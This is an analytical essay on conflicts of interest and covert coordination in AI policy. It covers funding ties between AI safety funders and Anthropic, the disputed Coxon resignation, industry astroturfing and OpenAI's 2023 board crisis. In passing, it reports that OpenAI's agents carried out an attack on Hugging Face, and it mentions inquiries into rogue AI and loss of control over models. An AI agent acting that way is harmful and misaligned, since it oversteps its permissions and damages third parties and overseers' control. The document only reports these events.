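According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and the federal government. The act mainly governs temporary staff exchanges between federal agencies and outside bodies such as states, universities and non-profits. People on these exchanges are subject to the criminal law that bars officials from taking part in decisions affecting their own finances or those of their outside employer. That law does not cover congressional staff.

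Congress has its own ethics rules for fellows paid by outside organisations. Senate Rule 41 requires a fellow who works full-time for more than ninety days to accept the Senate's code of conduct in writing, and her supervisor must tell the ethics committee who pays her and how much. Under the House Ethics Manual, offices are not to give such fellows duties that benefit the sponsoring organisation, except by broadening the fellow's own knowledge.

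The House guidance resembles Stretton's proposal but covers only the sponsor. Horizon sells nothing, so a licensing law would not benefit it. Any gain would go to people who had invested in an AI company and also financed the foundation that financed Horizon. Rules limited to a fellow's direct sponsor do not cover those investors' interests.

Horizon was also following an established practice. TechCongress, which Zwetsloot and Levine both cited in Horizon's defence, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One worked in the House Speaker's office and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, modelled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellowships for health professionals. That foundation's wealth came from shares in Johnson & Johnson, a company with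 a large stake in health law. A strict version of Stretton's rule would therefore end some fellowships that few people in Washington consider scandalous. That may be a reason to look harder at the older programmes, but critics of Horizon should say whether they would apply the rule to everyone.

Horizon helps to fund two of the programmes its defenders compare it with, which weakens these comparisons. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of Horizon's grants, lists $240,000 for TechCongress and $150,000 for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also places fellows in government. The grants may have come after 2023, and both programmes are much older than Horizon, but anyone who cites the programmes today as independent examples ought to mention the grants.

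### Funders with a stake in AI companies

Open Philanthropy had links with AI companies before the fellowship began. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, which Levine described as support for safety work and not an investment. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky, who then ran it, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy. This unusually frank disclosure let readers consider those ties when judging the grant, but it did not make Karnofsky more impartial.

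Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He told Politico that he had invested to promote safety and that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work." According to WFTV, a spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They have not named the non-profit.

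The pledge removes Moskovitz's reason to favour Anthropic for his own enrichment, but he still cares about his philanthropic work, which would have more to spend if Anthropic did well. Securities law distinguishes between personal gain and charitable interests. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, set up a donor-advised fund that has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of the company's shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Hastings cannot take that money back, yet investors still learned of the fund's interest. Outsiders can't get similar information about Moskovitz and Tuna's stake while the non-profit that holds it remains unnamed. If that non-profit also makes grants for AI policy, its grantees may not know that their funder gains when Anthropic's share price rises.

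People could also have duties to both sides without having a financial interest. When Politico published its report, Luke Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and also sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. But a director owes a duty to the company, and Muehlhauser's other job was to decide which critics and would-be regulators of AI companies received money. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had become a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a few months after RAND received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy to spend at his discretion. A RAND spokesman said that RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee".

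Anthropic still calls all five trustees "financially disinterested" in its stock market filing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The description rules out owning shares but not friendships, shared causes or former colleagues. Shah, who chairs the trust, was once a managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded. This connection is no sign of bias, but the description would not disclose it.

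Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei is both a personal and a financial tie. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes Karnofsky's share options and stock units in Amodei's disclosed holding of about 241 million shares, so the law treats the couple's interests as joined. The founders' pledges imply an average stake of about $20 billion each at the listing price, so a founder who gave away the promised 80% would still have about $4 billion. While Karnofsky directed AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, any grant that affected Anthropic's prospects could affect his household's wealth, whatever his motives.

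### When the reviewers depend on AI money

A rule against holding shares can miss a reviewer's larger dependence on a company, through social ties to its staff or donations from them. Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's staff have many social ties to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers.

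A hypothetical evaluator has a budget of $10 million and owns no Anthropic shares, but it receives $4 million a year from Anthropic employees who each give a fixed fraction of their shares' value. If its report on a new Claude model lowers the share price by 10%, it loses $400,000 in donations, and it could lose more because the report may well anger some donors. The evaluator satisfies the rule but still has a financial interest in a favorable result.

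The direction of a bias can be hard to predict. Redwood Research, which helped to analyse the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, depended on money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. That might have encouraged Redwood to be severe. But OpenAI had chosen Redwood for the job, and the prospect of donations from OpenAI's staff or more work from its managers might have encouraged leniency. There is no evidence that either influenced the findings, and readers could compare them with a second outside group's work on the same breach.

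In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her main evidence is Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That figure was a forecast, and Redwood's existing grant came from a funder whose money is mostly from Facebook. But Anthropic has since listed, and most of its staff will be able to sell or give away most of their shares from spring 2027. The founders' pledges alone are worth fourteen times the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

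Charities may adapt to funders' priorities without being asked. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that they tend to reshape their programmes "toward where the money is". Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A funder could also reject PauseAI US because it disagrees with the group's strategy, and a published list of grants would not show the reason. Funders would also have to explain their refusals, which they rarely do.

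Transformer's article is an example of careful disclosure, because readers learn about its funding ties in the text and don't have to look for a separate funding page. The sentence that names Karnofsky as a co-founder of Open Philanthropy also discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's primary funder, and the paragraphs that discuss two other donors to Transformer's publisher identify them as donors. The disclosure about Coefficient Giving comes a little late, though, because an earlier paragraph calls it one of the world's largest research-driven grantmakers without mentioning the tie.

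### Whether a past affiliation must be disclosed

Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance the company somewhat from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo quote two remarks from a 2025 Wired article. Daniela Amodei said of the movement's name, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write Claude's constitution, called it "not a theme of the organization".

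The first remark is about how Daniela Amodei sees herself, and she is the best authority on that. Askell's claim is about the company, so others can check it, and the evidence is mixed. Transformer reports that Askell, Clark and Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann wrote a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Nearly thirty employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Three of them were recruiters. But the group was a tiny part of a company that employed 5,300 people by November. Anthropic can have far closer links to the movement than its rivals do even if most of its staff have nothing to do with it.

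A general duty to declare past membership would be a mistake. People change their minds, so a label is weak evidence of what someone now thinks. Governments have also used such declarations to intimidate people. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the United States Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list, because members had lost their jobs and been put in danger when their membership became known. This concern has some relevance in 2026, when a memo circulating in the White House calls the Amodeis' links to the movement "the Anthropic knot".

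A past tie needs disclosing when it still affects a decision. If Anthropic chooses an outside reviewer that Coefficient Giving funds, the public should know that Anthropic's president is married to Coefficient's co-founder, whether or not either of them identifies as an effective altruist. Dario Amodei's old pledge matters if he recommends charities to his staff, but hardly at all if he is negotiating for computer chips. Rejecting the label is a problem only when it replaces an answer. If someone asks whether the company has close links to effective altruism, the reply "I don't identify with that terminology" is true but invites a false conclusion, much like Leila's remark about what most of her team works on.

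### A licensing bill under three rules

Nadia, a hypothetical policy fellow, is drafting an AI licensing bill for a senator. A non-profit pays her $105,000 a year, and 40% of its funding comes from a foundation whose founders own shares in a large AI company. One clause she writes gives companies with at least fifty safety staff a licence within thirty days, while everyone else may wait a year. She believes that large safety teams make models safer, but the clause would also give that company a long head start over smaller rivals.

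Under a public disclosure rule, the senator's office publishes the bill with a note on who paid Nadia, who funds the non-profit and what shares they own. A start-up's lawyer reads the note, finds the clause and complains, and the committee asks another expert whether fifty is a sensible number. Disclosure works here because the lawyer had the motive and the knowledge to use it. If Nadia's preference had been written into a technical definition that very few people understood, the note might have changed nothing.

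Recusal would take Nadia off the bill. The senator's other technology aide also covers farming and broadband, so he would ask the companies' lobbyists how to define an advanced model, and the bill would depend on people with a stronger interest than hers. A narrower recusal might avoid this by having her write the definitions and explain the technology while a colleague on the public payroll decides who qualifies for a quick licence. That works if the clauses are separable, and in this bill they mostly are. Stretton's rule would go further than either version, since a foundation concerned with AI policy in general has an interest in nearly everything an AI fellow does.

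A ban on outside pay makes the senator responsible for the expert's salary. It ends the funder's control over her current income but not her future income, because she may hope to work later for a group that the same foundation supports. A ban would also leave the post empty if Congress did not provide the money. Salaries for one such expert for each of the hundred senators would cost $10.5 million a year, less than a sixth of the nearly $69 million that, according to Lazzaro, five large technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Zwetsloot has said that offices should ideally have their own permanent experts and that he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary.

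Until then, disclosure with a narrow recusal seems the best of these options. The senator keeps someone who understands the subject, outsiders learn what to look for, and a person not paid by her funder's investors handles the clause most likely to favour them.

### Rules on paper and their enforcement

Disclosure of financial ties has reached the third stage of the adoption ladder in several places, and partly the fourth. The Senate requires reports on who pays fellows, charities file tax returns that outsiders can compile, and Anthropic had to describe its insiders' holdings before it could sell shares to the public. The gaps are in the newer channels. Anthropic plans to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund that it will own as a limited liability company. Unlike a foundation, such a company need not publish its tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities,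 but Wolfolds points out that this transparency is voluntary.

Disclosure of personal ties is mostly voluntary. Open Philanthropy disclosed such ties in detail on a 2017 grant page, though no law required it to. Critics have proposed disclosing ideological ties as well, but they have not agreed on what anyone should declare. The case for a binding rule on ideological ties is weak, except where a funder selects people for their beliefs.

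Politico's report on Horizon embarrassed the people involved, but no fellow, official or funder is known to have lost a post or grant, or faced any other sanction, because of it. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its Horizon fellow full-time.

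## When coordination among allies becomes covert

David Skaggs suspected that Open Philanthropy had used Horizon to hide its own role in Congress. Critics have since accused AI safety advocates more broadly of planning campaigns together in secret and then presenting the results as the independent views of many people. Better disclosure of funding would not settle whether this is true, because groups that share a donor may never speak to each other, and people with no financial ties can still plan a campaign in private.

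### What an accuser has to show

In a hypothetical case, three small charities publish articles on the same Monday morning, each calling for a law that makes AI companies report hacking incidents. A blogger notices the timing and accuses them of acting together. The directors may simply share beliefs and have reacted the same way after reading about the same hack on Friday. The charities may share a funder that supports them because it likes their views, though the directors never discussed the articles. They may have run an open joint campaign, agreeing to publish together and naming each other in their articles. Or they may have agreed on the date and arguments in secret, and agreed to tell anyone who asked that each charity had the idea by itself.

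The blogger could see the same three articles at the same hour in every version, so he can't tell from the timing which version is true. To establish covert coordination, he needs evidence of a plan, such as a message, a contract or a participant willing to talk. He also needs evidence that somebody hid the plan, for example by denying it, asking others to keep quiet or using a false name. And the secret has to matter to the people who didn't know it. A legislator who counted the articles as three separate opinions would have good reason to feel misled if one person had written them all, but she would hardly care if the directors had only agreed on when to publish.

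A shared donor or an old friendship makes joint planning easier, so it can be a good reason to ask whether allies coordinated. It isn't enough to show that they did, because friends and fellow grantees do most things without a joint plan.

Private preparation is usually harmless too. Campaigners keep their drafts to themselves and brief reporters under embargo, giving them a story early in return for a promise to hold it until an agreed time. This secrecy ends when the story appears. It becomes a problem if people keep hiding the planning afterwards, especially from someone who asks about it directly.

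This standard favours anyone who conceals things well, since they leave little evidence. If an accuser can't meet it, the charge is unproven, but that doesn't show that the accused are innocent. The burden still has to fall on the accuser, because nobody can prove that they never had a conversation.

### The RAND proposal and Biden's order

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at the think tank RAND, was promoting a plan for Congress to require licences for advanced AI. On 19 April he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. According to Politico, he wrote that he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He added that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

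Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, confirmed the email and said Alstott had made the request because the document wasn't final. That is plausible, since researchers often circulate drafts privately. Alstott also avoided borrowing RAND's authority by saying that it had not issued the proposal. But forty congressional staff is a wide readership for a draft, and they were the people who could turn it into law. A start-up that would have needed a licence could not respond to the proposal while those staff were forming their views. Hiday's explanation also accounts better for keeping the document private than for withholding the attribution, although an author may reasonably not want his name on an unfinished text.

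The email is good evidence that Alstott wanted to keep his proposal from the public, but weaker evidence of joint planning, because it shows him looking for support and not what anyone agreed to do. He was also looking outside effective altruism, in a network that depended on a different billionaire, which would be odd if he were part of a conspiracy. Nothing suggests that he hid his authorship from the congressional staff. By October his views were public anyway, since he had testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, and RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had recommended licensing to a House committee and in the Washington Post. Alstott could have avoided most of the suspicion by posting the text publicly, marked as a draft.

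In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had also helped draft the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that October. His sources were a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. The order required companies training the largest models to report to the government on them and their safety tests, which was close to what Open Philanthropy and groups it funded wanted. According to the report, Matheny told his staff that national security officials had asked RAND for analyses of catastrophic risk.

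If officials asked RAND for help, they knew who was advising them, so RAND did not deceive them. The public didn't know, and some people would have judged the reporting rule differently if they had. But a government that takes outside advice on a rule is at least as responsible as its advisers for disclosing who they are. The case is better evidence of a problem with how governments consult experts than of a secret plan among advocates. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

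### A "complex", a subpoena and a memo

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and was formerly his "AI czar", gave the supposed network its best-known name. Scribner reported in September 2026 that Sacks argues organisations linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025, after Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building, Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

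The phrase plays on President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", which generals and arms makers could form just by wanting the same things. If Sacks means that a few donors fund many groups with similar views, he is right, and much of the evidence is in published lists of grants. But neither this funding nor Clark's essay, which was also public, is evidence of hidden planning.

While fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI used a subpoena to try to find out whether he was behind some of its critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with the subpoena, in which OpenAI asked for private messages. Calvin said that Musk had no part in Encode. A subpoena can produce messages that prove a joint plan, which studying timestamps cannot do. But it can also frighten a small organisation out of politics, and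 a company with an interest in silencing its critics is poorly suited to investigate them.

The memo that reached the White House in September 2026 makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. Curi and Caputo report that its author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Dario Amodei among the builders. He or she also mentions Bankman-Fried, and brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without connecting them directly to Amodei. The memo's evidence for a network consists largely of marriages, old jobs and shared causes. Effective altruists did build a pipeline of sorts, but they advertised it so that people would apply for its fellowships.

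The memo is also private planning, since an outsider whom Axios didn't name wrote it to help officials attack an opponent. Political staff share such memos all the time. Anyone who considers advocates' private messages sinister should be equally worried by this one.

### How Jacob Coxon left Anthropic

The accusation that attracted the most attention concerns Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher. He worked at OpenAI for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, before moving to Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His thread drew more than 170 million views. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied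 that Coxon was correct.

Coxon's critics soon noticed how well the announcement had gone. According to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that takes Sacks's side, the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, and Coxon's thread appeared 18 minutes later. Within 15 minutes of the thread's appearance, Calvin, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had shared it. The fourteenth person to share it, about 27 minutes in, worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. Sacks laid out the sequence on the podcast All-In. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) includes a French translation of podcast remarks that closely match his and call the announcement an orchestrated manoeuvre.

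The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the case at greatest length. It argued that effective altruists had planned an effort that ran from the Hugging Face attack in July, through an open letter by AI company staff and an outside investigation of the attack, to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace on 12 September. These claims look different when considered separately.

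| The Review's claim | What weakens or explains it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Two congressmen brought forward AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack | By the Review's own account, one was an amended version of an earlier bill | Quick reactions to alarming news |
| Page Hedley, who helps lead the non-profit Guidelight, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which got $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund | The fund collapsed in 2022, and Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025 | A past job |
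| Guidelight's Steven Adler gave money to a political committee that Anthropic largely finances | Many people give to committees without consulting the other donors | A shared political aim |
| Encode gets money from two organisations founded and led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | Encode discloses both. Tallinn only co-founded one of them, the Future of Life Institute, which others have led | A shared funder |
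| The investigators of the attack have old ties to effective altruism | OpenAI brought them in | Acquaintance |
| The Journal published 18 minutes before the thread | An embargo would explain it | Ordinary press planning |
| Calvin and Kokotajlo shared the thread within 15 minutes | Coxon says he had sought advice from AI safety people | Probable advance notice |

Some of the personal details are gossip. The Review reports that Buck Shlegeris, a founder of Redwood Research, once dated Caroline Ellison, which has no bearing on whether anyone planned Coxon's resignation. The marriage between Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, and Paul Christiano matters more because he recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. It is a conflict of interest that readers of a report on OpenAI should know about, but it gives no reason to think that either of them helped Coxon.

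Someone could use the same method to call the Review's article a Palantir operation. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper and later co-founded Palantir, whose chief technology officer has compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Sacks edited the newspaper as a student. A chart of these links would provide no more evidence of a plan than the Review has.

The newsletter Amuse on X traces the funding in more detail. In 2025 Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of $516,000 to Encode, over $2 million to the AI Futures Project and $1.635 million to the AI Policy Institute. Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, and the newsletter gives no evidence that the AI Policy Institute's grant reached his employer. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, but the newsletter concedes that no document shows him directing anyone's post. Coxon accused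 Anthropic by name a couple of months before its stock market listing, which counts against a plot in the company's favour. Mowshowitz adds that companies hoping to profit from fear of extinction would not discourage their own staff from talking about it.

### Was he a planted activist?

Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, first took Coxon's story at face value and then changed his mind. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) describes Coxon as a long-time "doomer" who entered the industry with an agenda and deliberately timed when he went public. He notes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that had reportedly received effective altruist money. He also cites a $20,159 scholarship that Coxon is said to have received in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and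 Tuna's foundation, though he calls the exact figure "online gossip". 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, has long encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

Goertzel is right that Coxon's worries predate his job. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile based partly on an interview with Coxon, says that as a schoolboy he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. But the rest of the profile doesn't describe an infiltrator. Coxon worked on making models more capable, and a friend tried and failed to persuade him that this was dangerous. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and he wasn't a major figure among San Francisco's AI safety advocates. If the movement had sent him to OpenAI, he then spent three years helping to build what it feared. Public careers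 advice to thousands of readers is also very different from an instruction to one of them.

Coxon says that he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. This would explain the fast reposts. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the network planned his resignation. She might put the chance of three reposts within 15 minutes at 90% if it did, and at 80% if Coxon made up his own mind and told a few people what was coming. The reposts should then raise her suspicion only from 20% to 22%, since 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64) is about 0.22. They would be strong evidence against a claim that nobody knew in advance, but Coxon did not claim that in the interview.

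A network can be ready for an event it did not plan, though many accusers seem to assume that an organised response must have had an organised cause. The local activists behind the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, for example, had been preparing for a boycott before Rosa Parks was arrested. Parks, an officer of the local branch of the NAACP, knew several of them. They didn't arrange her arrest, but they had leaflets out by the next morning.

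### What Coxon told Fox News

Coxon's own denials are harder to defend. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon answered, "Not at all." Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quoted the exchange the next day alongside the list of early reposters.

Two weeks later the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. It cited two people who knew of the arrangement and an email, sent the day of the Fox interview, in which the firm tried to book him for another interview. DEY.'s clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky and, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics. Gebru is one of effective altruism's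 fiercest critics, so the firm is unlikely to be part of that movement. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, though according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), he said he did this after posting. The blogger Ann Althouse, in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), thought the denial left loopholes in the words "work", "organizations" and "before". Her title comes from a reply to the doubters, and one of her readers pointed out that sincerity doesn't answer the accusation, since sincere people can coordinate too.

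The denials could be consistent with the email. DEY. may have offered help after the thread took off, and Coxon may have thought Baier was asking whether somebody had put him up to resigning. But Pirate Wires also reported, according to RedState, that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, someone told the firm beforehand. This is the best lead so far on concealed joint planning, but confirming it would take a dated message or a named witness, because the email about Coxon was written the day after he posted.

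Even without it, "Not at all" was a misleading answer from a man who had briefed a newspaper and taken advice from AI safety people. Baier's viewers wanted to know whether they were watching one employee's protest or a campaign, and they came away with the wrong idea. Their mistake was about the publicity and didn't affect the content of the warning, which Hubinger had endorsed under his own name while still working at Anthropic. Coxon also hadn't claimed to expose a secret. He rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

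An honest answer would have done him little harm. He could have told Baier that he decided alone and then asked people he trusted to help him be heard. By denying that he had asked for help, he made ordinary publicity look like something to hide and gave his opponents weeks of material to use against him.

### A letter that named its helpers

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter handled the same problem better. About 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed it in late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. They asked the government to slow the development of AI that automates AI research. The published text acknowledged "organizational support from two independent nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI".

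The letter was an open joint campaign. Collecting 1,300 names across rival companies took planning, and the organisers told readers who had helped. The Stanford Review could look up Guidelight's leaders and Encode's donors because the letter had named both groups. The Review then treated what it found as part of a hidden design.

The disclosure was incomplete. "Organizational support" might mean lending a website or writing every word, and the sentence didn't say who paid for the work or who funds the two groups. Still, a reader who distrusted Encode learned of its role before deciding how much weight to give the letter. Coxon could have added a similar line to his thread.

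If a campaign is open about its helpers, opponents can attack them instead of the argument, as the Review did. But a campaign that hides its helpers will probably face the same attack later, along with a charge of deception.

### The other side's campaigns

Opponents of regulation also coordinate, and journalists have found better evidence of concealment among them than anyone has produced against the advocates. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the AI industry, has a non-profit sister organisation called Build American AI. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. She knew because she had received an offer herself. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, by a journalist critical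 of the industry, collects this and several related cases.

Viewers who see a favourite influencer worry about China will normally assume the opinion is the influencer's own. They would judge the video differently if they knew that a lobby had paid for it and suggested the theme. The offers are evidence of a plan, and a staff member at one of the agencies said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Whether a particular video deceived anyone depends on whether it carried a label saying who had paid.

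Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, found that a contractor for Build American AI was using fake, AI-generated journalists to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future said it hadn't known about the platform and that a vendor had used it without permission. Johnston and Lorenz also connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. If they identified its owner correctly, someone was posing as a violent AI safety advocate to discredit real ones. That would be a clear case of covert coordination, and much worse than a misleading answer about a publicist.

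The Trump administration has campaigned more openly against effective altruism. Forlini reported that in mid-September the Pentagon, its secretary and one of its under secretaries attacked the movement within days of one another. Their similar language suggests either shared beliefs or a joint campaign. But they spoke under their own names, so voters knew whom to hold responsible.

This undercuts the suggestion that secret coordination is a habit peculiar to effective altruists, though it doesn't excuse Coxon's answer to Baier. Obsolete also addresses astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support, arguing that if money and planning could buy a hundred million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better reputation by now.

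### Inquiries and rules

By early October, Mowshowitz could list several official investigations that had followed the events of that summer: a Federal Trade Commission investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, a subpoena from California's attorney general to OpenAI, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI. These investigations concerned hacking incidents and the loss of control over models, not the ties among AI safety groups. Kokotajlo, whom Sacks had placed at the centre of the network, testified as an expert at the Senate hearing, alongside the president of METR.

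An official inquiry into the network could obtain the group chat and DEY.'s correspondence, which would settle most of the disputes about Coxon. But Congress would then be reading the private messages of people who have broken no law, just to learn who helped a man publicise his resignation, and it is unclear whether it should. A voluntary account from Coxon and the firm would answer the same questions without setting that precedent.

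American law requires little openness about such coordination. Paid lobbyists who contact legislators have to register and report their clients, but friends who agree to share a post do not, nor does a publicist who books interviews. Election rules don't clearly require influencers to say when a political group has paid them. The norm of open coordination therefore sits between the first and second stages of the adoption ladder. The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" practised it, but no major advocacy group is known to have made it a written rule for its staff.

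The clearest known sanction was on the industry's side. After Johnston exposed the AI "journalists", Leading the Future said it had ended its dealings with the vendor behind them.

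## Legitimate procedure: the removal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board

A board thinking of dismissing its chief executive usually has to plan in private. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors planned Sam Altman's removal so secretly that he, most of the staff and the company's largest investor learned of it only as it took effect. Five days after the vote, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors were giving up their seats.

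The public record of Altman's removal is unusually extensive for a boardroom fight because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued Altman and the company, and Musk's lawyers questioned the main participants under oath.

### What the board was entitled to do

OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business. The charity was founded in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise capital. Microsoft put $10 billion into that arm in 2023, but investors had no vote on the charity's board, which governed everything OpenAI did. When it announced the removal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most of the directors were independent and that those directors held no shares in the company.

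Three directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. If Altman and Brockman voted together, all four other directors had to agree to outvote them.

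David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the duties of such a board to the jury in Musk's case. A charity has no owners, so its directors owe care and loyalty to its mission. They oversee the people who run it, and one of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If they conclude he isn't advancing the mission, they may dismiss him. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and OpenAI's lawyer attacked him for knowing nothing about AI. But the law firm that reviewed the removal for OpenAI also found that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss Altman.

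Directors can use this power sensibly only if they know what is happening at the company. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Directors of a charity who have such doubts have a duty to act, though not necessarily to dismiss the CEO.

### The directors' doubts and Sutskever's memo

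Some of these doubts went back about a year. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, gives several causes. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said he didn't benefit from it. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

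In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman wanted her off the board. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. This is hard to attribute to forgetfulness, since it concerned who would sit on the board that supervised him.

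Sutskever had his own complaints about Altman. When lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned him in October 2025, he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with him, according to excerpts in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Then several directors left in quick succession. The board shrank to six because the remaining directors had been arguing for more than a year about how to replace departed members, according to press reporting that Willison quotes in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*.

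Sutskever confided in Toner, and the three independent directors, or perhaps D'Angelo alone, asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought they should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman. He used email that disappears after it is read because he feared leaks.

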